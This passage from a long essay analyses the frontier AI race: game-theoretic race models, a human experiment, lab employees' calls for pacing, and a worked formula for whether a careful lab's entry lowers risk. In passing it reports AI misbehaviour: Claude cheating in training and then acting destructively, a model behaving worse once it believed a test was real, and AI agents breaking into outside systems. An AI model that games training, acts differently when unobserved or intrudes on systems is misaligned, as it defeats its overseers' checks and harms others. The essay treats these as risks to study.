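When the hazard is low, the firms face no dilemma because each expects to earn more if both race than if both pace, even allowing for the risk of disaster, though the public might prefer that both pace. When the hazard is high, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so even a selfish firm could not claim that competition forced it to race.

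In the middle range, both firms would prefer to pace, but each does best by racing if it expects the other to race. This is closer to a problem of trust than to the prisoner's dilemma people often see in the labs' situation, in which cheating is the better choice whatever the other side does. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a leader slows down until its rival catches up while the rival keeps racing. The leader ends up with 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. This loss of only about 1.5% is enough to rule out restraint. They chose the numbers for illustration, with a hazard near the top of the middle range, so the gap could easily be larger. But a company can truthfully say that competition prevents it from slowing down even when slowing down would reduce its profit only slightly.

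Pacing gets harder if firms can hide their newest models until release. A longer delay lets a cheating firm build a bigger lead before the other firm notices, and in the middle range pacing fails once the delay is too long. Secrecy therefore increases the danger here, whereas Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that knowledge does. The two results are compatible because teams that choose only once use knowledge of a rival's position to decide how many corners to cut, while firms that can react also use it to catch cheating.

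Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care about a disaster only because it would end their profits, and they note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about everyone else's losses. A lab founded out of fear of unsafe AI should therefore be more willing to slow down than the firms in the model. If it races whenever an ordinary profit-maximizer would, its concern about safety has little effect on its behavior.

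### How much the prize matters

Gan (2026) quantifies a similar bind in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. He models the period between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses the best human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capabilities research. The danger grows as AI gets more capable and shrinks as safety knowledge builds up. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them. The labs also compete for a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning it against a rival by 2.5.

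Each lab keeps the whole benefit of going faster but counts only its own share of the danger. Three labs acting together would accept another month's delay if it lowered the cumulative hazard (roughly, the monthly risks added up) by at least 0.25 percentage points. A lab racing against two others would accept the same delay only if it lowered the hazard by at least 8.3 points, 7.5 of which are due to the prize for winning the race.

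| Situation | Computing power spent on capabilities research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs, with no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
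| Common rule, with no limit on the delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule in the last row is much stricter than what AI executives usually mean by pacing. Labs would almost stop capabilities research, but AI would still get there in under six years because, in the model, computing power doubles every six months.

These figures describe a scenario, not a forecast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then set the pull of the prize to the strength that would make three labs spend half their computing power on research. The paper therefore can't show that real labs race because of the prize, only that impatience and shared danger are not enough to explain the racing if labs race this fast and the danger is this great. The prize also matters less if the danger is smaller. Averaged over two methods of calculation,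 it accounts for 65% of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule when racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and for 44% when that chance is 25%.

Gan concludes that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, but still achieves something. If one of the three labs slowed to the common-rule pace while the other two kept racing, his formula would put the chance of catastrophe at about 61% instead of 75%, a large reduction for one company to achieve. He finds that the rivals would in fact slow down partway, which would lower the chance further. The 61% figure depends on his assumption that the labs contribute equal and separate shares of the danger, and a lab that slowed down would give up much of its chance at the prize. But the model does not support the common argument that stopping alone would accomplish nothing.

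### What people do when they fall behind

Economists' models assume that players calculate well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analyzed the choices of 338 people who played a simple race in pairs. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) later had language models play the same game, and they describe its rules in *Humans Are More Diverse*. In each round, each player chooses either Safe, which moves them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moves them one and a half. Unsafe also pays more in that round, whatever the other player does. From the fifth round on, each round has a 20% chance of being the last.

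Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, while a player earned at most 2.4 in a round. But the winner could then lose everything. The chance of this was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a winner who had always chosen Unsafe, and half that for one who had chosen it half the time.

The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that players' general appetite for risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the rival had just chosen it.

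The effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. This result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the pattern seems to disappear or even reverse. The researchers looked for these patterns after their predictions had failed, so it would be unwise to rely on them before somebody repeats the experiment.

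The game also differs importantly from the labs' situation because only the winner could suffer the setback. A player who was behind therefore risked nothing by choosing Unsafe unless they went on to win. Nobody else was in danger, so players never had to decide whether to endanger other people, which is what makes the kind of choice Walzer describes a matter of conscience. The experiment is more useful for understanding how caution breaks down. OpenAI's hurry to release ChatGPT, apparently because of a rumor about Anthropic, looks a lot like a player responding to what it believes was its rival's last move.

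### The labs ask for a common limit

In July 2026, people at the labs began saying publicly that they were in this kind of bind. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) quotes its central request, that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, writes that the signers wanted the tools to slow down if it ever becomes necessary. They did not ask for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out.

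The statement's signers said that "intense competitive pressure" kept any single lab from slowing down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Altman told reporters that pacing was in everyone's interest and that OpenAI had helped with the statement's wording. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the list of signers from the day it appeared. Of the 1,134 people then on it, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta, and almost a quarter signed anonymously. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed, as did Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic less than two months later.

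In September, Pachocki wrote that racing ahead at all costs seems "absurd" to anyone who has taken in the stakes. He believed that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that he published this three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which the company advertised as a generational leap. In the same week, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon that AI could kill all humans, and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

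In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for pacing: AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when studying the alignment of such weak models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, he thought, researchers could learn a great deal from the models, and an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

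His plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would get lasting, employee-like access to each lab to check whether it keeps its promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government help, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step. That is a sensible place to start if Fudenberg and Koh are right about secrecy, because evaluators inside a lab can see models that its rivals can't.

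The essay falls short as a confession of dirty hands, though. Amodei presents building AI as a dilemma, but he does not say that Anthropic wronged anyone by competing. He also promises that coordinated pacing would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", so the company would give up very little to make up for what it had done. This promise is practical, because other companies are more likely to accept a plan that costs them less, but it reflects strategy rather than remorse. Hubinger, speaking for himself, came closer to an admission.

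According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Anthropic has also warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning appears in a leaked prospectus that lays out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion. Companies include such warnings largely to protect themselves if investors sue, which is nearly the opposite of accepting responsibility.

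DeepMind's leaders have made fewer statements of this kind. Fudenberg and Koh list Hassabis, along with Altman and Musk, among the executives who supported pacing soon after Amodei's essay.

### What the governments offered

Governments responded that September by agreeing to talk, not by limiting the speed of AI development. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the U.S. and China would begin formal talks by November. In China's account, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), they would discuss AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

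On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and that the commitments are voluntary. The one-page accord calls for four layers of controls and audits, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding". His adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start".

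Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and does not restrict how fast labs develop AI. In his model it would not slow the race, because each lab would still gain as much by going faster. Better safety work could help somewhat. If every lab had to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. The labs would respond by racing harder, raising the share they use for research from 50% to 75%, which would keep the chance from falling further.

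The labs can fairly say that they asked for a common limit and the government let them police themselves. The administration did not want a slowdown. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in early September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." But if competition is the problem, a lab should usually welcome rules that bind its competitors too. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted by Axios, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat bills in Massachusetts and other states that would require outside audits. There may have been good objections to those bills, but a company that says only the government can stop the race needs a very good reason to oppose mandatory audits.

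### A trap the labs helped to build

A man who promises the same house to two buyers faces a real dilemma, because he now has to break a promise, but nobody would accept that he had no choice. Similarly, under the Model Penal Code, which has influenced criminal law in many American states, defendants cannot plead duress if they recklessly put themselves in a situation where they were likely to be coerced.

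This objection applies more strongly to some labs than to others. DeepMind's founders could not have cited competition as a reason in 2010, when there was hardly any. But DeepMind has the best claim that a rival forced it to hurry after 2022, since Google had been holding its chatbot back from release. OpenAI has the weakest claim, because its release of ChatGPT ended that restraint. Anthropic's founders entered a race that they had helped to start as OpenAI employees.

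The race models also imply that founding another lab makes catastrophe more likely, which is a problem for anyone who uses them to excuse the labs. In Gan's model, adding a third lab to two others raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 75%. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, the danger grows with the number of teams and with their enmity, meaning how much they dread one another's success. OpenAI's founders feared a dictatorship under Hassabis, which puts them close to an enmity of 1, and they responded by founding another lab.

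Defenders can fairly reply that these models treat labs as interchangeable, so they cannot show whether an unusually careful newcomer would lower the danger. This criticism helps the strategy reading more than the tragic one.

A better reply for the tragic reading is that people can be in a real bind even if they helped to create it. The man with two buyers still has to decide who gets the house. Amodei and Altman still have to decide what to do now, when stopping would not undo GPT-3 or ChatGPT, and many of their employees had no part in the decisions behind those systems. This seems right, but having helped to create the bind adds to the leaders' responsibility. If Soares is right that anyone building superintelligence because of a race must try to end that race, people who helped to start it have a second reason they must try.

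### "Someone else would"

The tragic reading also depends on the belief that AI would arrive about as fast, and in worse hands, if the lab stayed out. Williams described a similar case in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons. He thinks the work is wrong, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man without his scruples who will pursue it more zealously. Williams disagreed with the many people who think it obvious that George should take the job, because their reasoning gives no weight to what George himself stands for.

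George knows who would replace him, but the labs' founders had to guess what entire companies would do. Their guess also gave them a reason to do something exciting and potentially very lucrative. Altman believed in 2015 that nobody could stop AI. That may be true in the long run, but Google was still holding back its chatbot seven years later, so his belief was least accurate about timing, which matters most if safety research needs time.

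The belief is much better founded in 2026. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI would carry on if Anthropic closed. China is harder to judge. Bessent was certain that it would not pause. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking it to start. American labs have not slowed down, so neither side can know what China would do if they did.

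The belief that a rival will race can also be self-fulfilling. In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms that expect each other to race will race, and each can then correctly say that the other would have done it anyway. If they had expected each other not to race, they could have had the outcome both prefer. In the experiment, too, players were more likely to switch to Safe after their rival had played Safe.

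A lab's leaders might answer that they can't trust their rivals to follow if they slow down, and that the least careful company would take the lead if the rivals didn't. This worry is serious and justifies refusing an unconditional stop. But a lab can offer to slow down if its competitors do the same and let outsiders check. In September 2026, a statement on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) called on the labs to negotiate such a framework among themselves immediately, without waiting for governments. Competition law might limit what they could agree to, but a lab could still publish the terms it would accept. If its leaders are sure that their rivals would refuse, they risk very little by making the offer, and a public refusal would be better evidence for their position than another essay defending it.

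## The case that taking part reduces risk

A lab that is unusually careful, unlike the interchangeable labs in the race models, could make AI safer by taking part. In a short version of this argument quoted by Lawfare, a site about law and national security, Anthropic calls developing such a dangerous technology "a calculated bet". The company thinks that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety.

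For a lab to reduce risk by taking part, being at the frontier has to bring in revenue and talented people, and give its researchers the strongest models to study. The lab then has to use these to do safety research, win better laws and set standards that its rivals copy. If it gets far enough ahead, it can also slow down at the most dangerous point and work more cautiously. Some of this could work without the rest, since a lab that never leads might still publish useful research.

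Amodei's own test, in his November essay, is whether overall risk is lower than it would be if Anthropic did not exist. In his January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that if one company does not build powerful AI, "others will do so nearly as fast". By writing "nearly", he concedes that each additional lab speeds up development a little. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic similarly says it might prefer the transition to take centuries but has to prepare for what it expects. Taking the pace of AI as given was more reasonable for Anthropic when it was new than it is now that the company is one of the leaders and its decisions help to set that pace.

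OpenAI made a version of the argument before Anthropic existed. Its 2018 charter said it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because advocacy on policy and safety would not be enough. In 2023 Altman also argued that releasing gradually stronger systems gives people and governments time to adapt, and lets the company learn from its mistakes while the stakes are low. This argument depends less on OpenAI being more careful than its rivals, because a chatbot that alarms legislators could reduce risk whoever made it. ChatGPT did get governments' attention, and within a year Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety. But its release also set off the surge in spending on AI.

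DeepMind's version has to be pieced together. Its founders sold the company to Google on conditions, apparently believing that a careful lab could do more inside a rich company than outside one. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested that no AI company could slow development without help from regulators. Hassabis also supported Amodei's call for pacing. So DeepMind seems to think it should stay in the race and support rules for everyone. That explains why DeepMind doesn't stop, but not how its taking part makes AI safer. Its taking part makes AI safer only if Google is more careful with Hassabis running its AI work than it would be with someone else. This is plausible, since he would have kept chatbots in the lab for longer, though he didn't get his way.

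### Money, people and models

Frontier AI brings in money, and some of it pays for precautions. Karpf notes that by September 2026 Anthropic had been profitable for two quarters in a row and was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. In January Amodei wrote that Anthropic runs classifiers, separate programs that detect and block answers that could help someone make a biological weapon. On some models they account for close to 5% of the total cost of serving users.

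Revenue also funds faster AI development. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, of the AI policy nonprofit Encode, listed things that made him doubt Anthropic. By Mowshowitz's summary, they include an in-house chip team, deals for $500 billion of computing power, and massive spending on computing to accelerate AI research. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and predated his call for pacing. They probably are ordinary for a frontier company, but that is a problem for the strategy, because revenue reduces risk only if the safety work it funds does more good than the acceleration does harm.

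A lab that hires talented people also takes them away from other work. Carlsmith led a team studying AI risk at Open Philanthropy before he joined Anthropic, as he recounts in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). His move helps only if he can do more at Anthropic than he could at the foundation. He may be able to, because millions of people talk to Claude.

The evidence that safety researchers need frontier models is better. Amodei describes an experiment in which Anthropic told Claude not to cheat but trained it in environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, concluded that it must be a "bad person", and behaved destructively in other ways. The researchers fixed this by telling Claude that it should cheat whenever it could because this would help them understand the training environments. Claude could then cheat without thinking of itself as bad. The researchers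 used Anthropic's real training environments, which outsiders don't have.

In another experiment, Anthropic's interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, changed a test model's internal state so that it treated the test as real use, and it then behaved worse. This suggests that a model's good behavior in a safety test may partly depend on detecting the test. Outsiders could run a similar experiment on a model that anyone can download, but not on the strongest closed models.

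If Amodei is right that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, though, Anthropic learned little about safety from its frontier models while it was establishing itself as a third competitor. He could fairly answer that nobody can start a lab in 2026 and have a frontier model to study the same year.

Research access also doesn't require a lab to lead the field. A commenter in *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, an online discussion of the 2023 document, recalled an employee saying that Anthropic wanted to stay close enough to the front for its research to be relevant, but not to lead, because leading would intensify the race. That strategy was more modest than the present one and would have kept most of the research benefit.

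### Influence on the law

Amodei writes that Anthropic supported and helped craft California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require large AI developers to disclose how they handle severe risks. Neither law applies to companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Amodei told Calvin that Anthropic had backed SB 53 when doing so was politically dangerous, and had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

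Nonprofits sponsored SB 53, so the bill would have existed without a lab's involvement. But when a frontier company supports a law that will bind it, other companies find it harder to argue that nobody could comply. Critics outside the industry can't offer that kind of support.

Anthropic had less success in Washington. In January Amodei complained that American policymakers had largely rejected even export controls on chips and "judicious regulation". In June, Amodei and Anthropic published proposals to let the government stop, or at least discourage, companies from releasing models with a serious chance of causing a catastrophe.

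Then in October, a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices leaked. Calvin objected that it would override significant parts of state law and make it enormously hard for the executive branch to block a dangerous system. Mowshowitz thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino said the draft put the company's published proposals into legislative language and did not include everything the company wanted. The ideas about pacing, for example, were so new, he said, that the company was still working out whether they could become law.

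By November, Amodei was writing that a federal bill should mainly set minimum standards that states could exceed in most areas. The critics may have changed his mind, or he may have thought so all along and the draft was clumsy. Either way, the episode weakens the claim that a safety-minded company's influence reliably improves legislation. Anthropic had the access that the strategy is meant to provide, and used it to circulate a bill that some of the people most worried about AI considered harmful.

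### What rivals copied

The race to the top depends on other labs copying good practices, and early readers wondered why rivals would. In *Anthropic*, his notes on the 2023 document, Matuschak complained that it did not discuss the enormous incentives to accelerate or whether other labs would take any notice of published safety work.

Amodei gives part of an answer in his November essay. Many of the people Anthropic hires join because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down that the practice was the reason. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in it. He thinks customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

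*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls this "a cool dynamic" but cautions that it can mislead. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite a safety practice whether or not they care about it, and rivals may then overestimate how much it matters for hiring. The mechanism also favors practices that candidates can see. An applicant can easily find out whether a company has published a safety policy, but not whether it takes the policy seriously when a launch is late.

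Safety policies are the best-known case of copying. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. Each company named dangerous capabilities in advance, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and promised to test for them and add safeguards as models approached them. OpenAI's first version was fairly strict on paper, allowing the company to release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower on a four-level scale. DeepMind called its own framework exploratory and planned to put it fully into practice by early 2025.

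Within eight months, both rivals had adopted frameworks with the same basic structure. It is harder to say how much of this was Anthropic's doing, because others were also pushing for such frameworks. The evaluator METR, under an earlier name, had helped develop the idea and was promoting it to the whole industry. The British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023. DeepMind's framework came out four days before the next summit, in Seoul, where 16 companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind. But Anthropic went first and showed that a company could make such promises and still compete. It probably brought its rivals' frameworks forward by some months and influenced what was in them. SB 53 now requires large developers in California to publish such a framework, which makes it harder for a company to drop the practice when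 it becomes inconvenient.

Competitors copied Anthropic's practice of publishing a framework, but their speed also helped persuade Anthropic to drop the most demanding promise in its own, a pledge to stop training if it could not be certain of safety. At the time, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reports.

A more recent example is easier to trace. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-like access. Altman called this "a great idea" and promised that OpenAI would do the same (quoted in Manton Reece, *Pacing the frontier*, 2026). In November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. Altman said pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks, so the company may already have been considering something similar, but he explicitly credited the idea he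 was copying.

Expensive practices are less likely to spread or last. Some other companies have adopted classifiers against biological weapons, but Amodei says that not all have, and that those that have could save money by removing them. He fears a prisoner's dilemma that no single company can solve voluntarily. He also writes that rivals have adopted aspects of Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on a written set of principles. That method helps make a better product, so they had a commercial reason to copy it. The race to the top seems to work best where responsible practices are cheap or profitable, and to need legislation elsewhere.

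Amodei writes that a leading company has more power to get its rivals to improve their safety practices, but he admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is therefore running two races, one toward superintelligence and one toward better safety practices, and getting others to join both. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate". He adds that a company could also get others to improve from second place or a tie for first. Amodei concedes that this would work to some extent, though less powerfully.

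### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how these costs and benefits trade off. The figures below are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is r_o if other companies lead and r_s if a new, more careful company leads. The newcomer has a chance w of leading. If it doesn't lead, it still improves the others' practices enough to lower their risk by s. Its entry also speeds up the race, which raises the risk by a, whoever leads.

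Without the newcomer, the risk is r_o. With it, the risk is w × r_s + (1 − w) × (r_o − s) + a. Subtracting the first from the second gives the change that entry makes:

change in risk = a − w(r_o − r_s) − (1 − w)s

Suppose r_o is 0.20, r_s is 0.15, s is 0.01 and a is 0.02. If the newcomer has a 30% chance of leading, the change is 0.02 − 0.015 − 0.007 = −0.002, so entry lowers the chance of catastrophe by a fifth of a percentage point. With a 20% chance of leading, the change is 0.02 − 0.010 − 0.008 = +0.002, so entry raises the chance of catastrophe by the same amount. At 25%, entry leaves it unchanged.

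The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the rest.

| Assumption | Chance of leading above which entry lowers risk |
|---|---|
| As in the example | 25% |
| Care makes a big difference (r_s = 0.02) | About 6% |
| Care makes almost no difference (r_s = 0.19) | None; entry always adds 0.01 |
| Rivals copy nothing (s = 0) | 40% |
| Rivals copy twice as much (s = 0.02) | Any chance above zero |
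| Entry adds more risk through speed (a = 0.03) | 50% |

Amodei's optimism about alignment matters a great deal to this argument. He believes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", which corresponds to the second row, where even a small chance of success justifies taking part. Someone who thinks that nobody can align superintelligence soon will assume something closer to the third row, where a careful winner is hardly safer than a careless one. Two people who differ on this can therefore disagree about whether Anthropic should exist, even if they agree about everything it has done.

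A small error can also reverse the result. With a 30% chance of leading, entry lowers risk if r_s is 0.15, but if the founders have overestimated their own carefulness and r_s is really 0.16, entry raises risk by 0.001. Founders would struggle to notice such a small error, and a flattering view of themselves would make it more likely. The strategy reading and the self-deception reading can use the same formula and disagree only about whether the founders estimated r_s correctly.

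The formula also shows why trying harder to lead can be a mistake. In the example, raising w from 20% to 30% lowers risk by 0.004. If the extra effort speeds up the race enough to add more than 0.004 to a, the lab would do better not to make it. A lab can ignore this if it only wants to justify having entered, but Anthropic has to keep deciding how fast to go.

Nobody knows the real values to put in the formula. So8res quotes Amodei as telling Anderson Cooper in September that the chance of things going wrong is "not all that high", while Amodei's colleague Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Estimates of how much the labs sped up AI range from days to years, and nobody has converted them into added risk. In Gan's model, where a third lab is no more careful than the other two and teaches them nothing, its entry adds 22 percentage points to the risk.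 An effect close to that size would far outweigh the benefits in this example. The formula also leaves out any effect that being in the lead has on s, although Amodei thinks rivals copy a leader more.

### Whether there will be a lead to spend

CA23 infers a bolder version of the strategy from Anthropic's behavior. The company would race ahead, use its lead to do alignment research, then complete the intelligence explosion (the rapid growth in capability once AI improves itself) and gamble on a pivotal act. A pivotal act is a drastic step, made possible by very powerful AI, that would stop anyone else from causing a catastrophe. CA23 considers the strategy deeply flawed but begins by defending it.

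One defense of the strategy is that existential security, a lasting state in which humanity is safe from destroying itself, is very hard to reach, and this is one of very few fully laid-out plans for reaching it. The shortage of plans gives critics a reason to offer their own, but it isn't evidence that this one would work. CA23 also grants that the strategy might be optimal if the risk of misalignment is negligible. Amodei can't use this defense, since he calls that risk real and wants the industry to slow down because of it.

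Another defense is that Anthropic's models are obviously less misaligned than OpenAI's in everyday use. Customers and outside researchers can check this claim, and it is some evidence that r_s is lower than r_o. But it concerns today's models, and a company could be better at preventing ordinary misbehavior without being any closer to controlling a superintelligence. Claude has also broken into outsiders' systems during tests, so a model can be less misaligned than its competitors and still behave badly.

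CA23's most uncomfortable defense of Anthropic is that the company might be justified in gaining power because people today are not very moral. If governments and voters would use superintelligence badly, a company with better values could do more good by controlling it. The argument might be correct, but it requires the company to be right about its own virtue, and Niebuhr warned against that kind of moral confidence.

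The plan's most practical weakness is the pause. If Anthropic's lead is under a month, as CA23 expects, and its rivals keep going, the company can pause for less than a month before it loses the position that was supposed to justify the race. If AI is doing much of the research by then, a month might contain as much work as a year does now. But the AI would be doing that work before anyone had finished checking whether it was trustworthy, and the same speed would help rivals catch up.

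The length of pause needed depends on how hard alignment is. In *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously*, a critic recounts agreeing with Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, that a lot depended on whether there was a 15% chance that aligning superintelligence would require a pause of ten years or more. Hatfield-Dodds put the chance at about 5%. The critic conceded that, at 5%, it would be hard to know whether to worry more about that possibility or about catastrophic misuse, but suspected that Anthropic's employees had biased reasons for choosing a low number. A commenter there thought that the company's leaders rated the danger from totalitarian regimes about twice as highly as he did, and that outspoken members of its alignment science team were closer to his own view. If he is right, the leaders have a stronger reason to value winning the AI race than some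 of their own alignment researchers do.

No company is likely to get a ten-year lead, and Amodei's published plan doesn't rely on one. In January he proposed denying chips to authoritarian countries, which would give democracies a buffer that they could "spend" on building AI more carefully. Companies there would compete under a common legal framework. In a policy document about AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic suggests the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. They would have to close loopholes in export controls and stop Chinese labs from copying American models through their outputs.

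This answers part of CA23's objection, because a country could have a year's lead even if its top companies were only weeks apart. But Anthropic could not use that lead to slow down by itself. Its American rivals would have to slow down too, which would take a law or an agreement. That makes influence on legislation much more important to the strategy than being ahead, and Anthropic's record so far is weakest on federal legislation.

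In November Amodei promised that Anthropic would unilaterally wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. He called this a first small step and an experiment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström, a critic who had compared the labs to a car speeding through fog near the Grand Canyon, says the pledge would slow the car from 90 kilometers an hour to about 85. Even if, as he optimistically assumes, six more generations of Claude separate the start of full recursive self-improvement from the most dangerous systems, the waits would total only 84 days.

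Häggström is right that 14 days is very little time for a problem that might take years to solve. But if CA23 is also right about Anthropic's lead, waiting that long could use up half of it. The actual loss is probably smaller, since the company's older models can continue capabilities research during the wait.

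## What became of the safeguards at DeepMind and OpenAI

A 14-day wait matters only if the company keeps to it when a rival is about to pull ahead. DeepMind and OpenAI made much larger promises about their future conduct, some more than a decade ago, and events have since tested several. The founders of both labs suspected that money or a powerful owner might change them, so while they still wanted limits, they tried to restrict what they could do later.

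### DeepMind's ethics board

Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating the terms on which Google would buy DeepMind. *DeepMind and Google*, an article in the magazine 1843, reports that the lab would operate as a separate entity within Google, which paid $600 million for it. The two companies also signed an unpublished contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. 9to5Google, drawing on the same article, reports that the contract prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property. An ethics board would have sole control of any AGI the lab built, "whenever it may be created".

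Google's concession was narrower than it sounds, because the board's control applied only to AGI, and no public account explains who would decide that a system had reached that level. Nobody outside knew who sat on the board, though all three of DeepMind's founders were rumored to. If they did, the agreement checked Google but not DeepMind. According to the *Book review* of Mallaby's history, Suleyman had pressed hardest for a board.

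DeepMind's managers evidently didn't think the contract was enough, because they went on to negotiate for more independence. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), a summary of a Wall Street Journal story, lists a partial spinout and a legal structure of the kind nonprofits use among their proposals. Google's parent company, Alphabet, called off the talks in April 2021. Google executives would hold most seats on the ethics board reviewing DeepMind's work. It is unclear whether the board in the earlier agreement still existed by then or had ever done anything.

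DeepMind's founders probably had the most bargaining power before they sold to Google. Afterward they depended on Google for money and computing power, and Alphabet had little reason to give up control of a company it already owned. DeepMind had wanted to be separate, but it became the center of Google's AI work when Google merged it with Google Brain in 2023. Hassabis organized researchers into "strike teams", a method he had learned in the video game industry, and moved them onto shared code. According to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), this helped Gemini overtake OpenAI's models on benchmarks within two and a half years.

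### Weapons, and the framework that replaced the board

The founders' other condition in 2014 was that Google keep their technology out of military use. In 2018, after employees protested a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone footage, Google made a similar promise for the whole company. It published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms.

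Google deleted that list in February 2025. Hassabis, who had once wanted a ban on military use, now defended the company's decision to go without one. In a blog post, he and another Google executive, James Manyika, argued that the world had changed, which may be true. They wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security. It is unknown whether the 2014 condition still binds anyone, because the contract is unpublished.

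DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is a much more detailed safeguard than the ethics board, but Google can rewrite it at any time. The 2025 version describes some protections as recommendations for the whole industry, on the grounds that they do little good unless every developer adopts them. That may well be correct, but it gives Google a reason to do less if a rival is careless.

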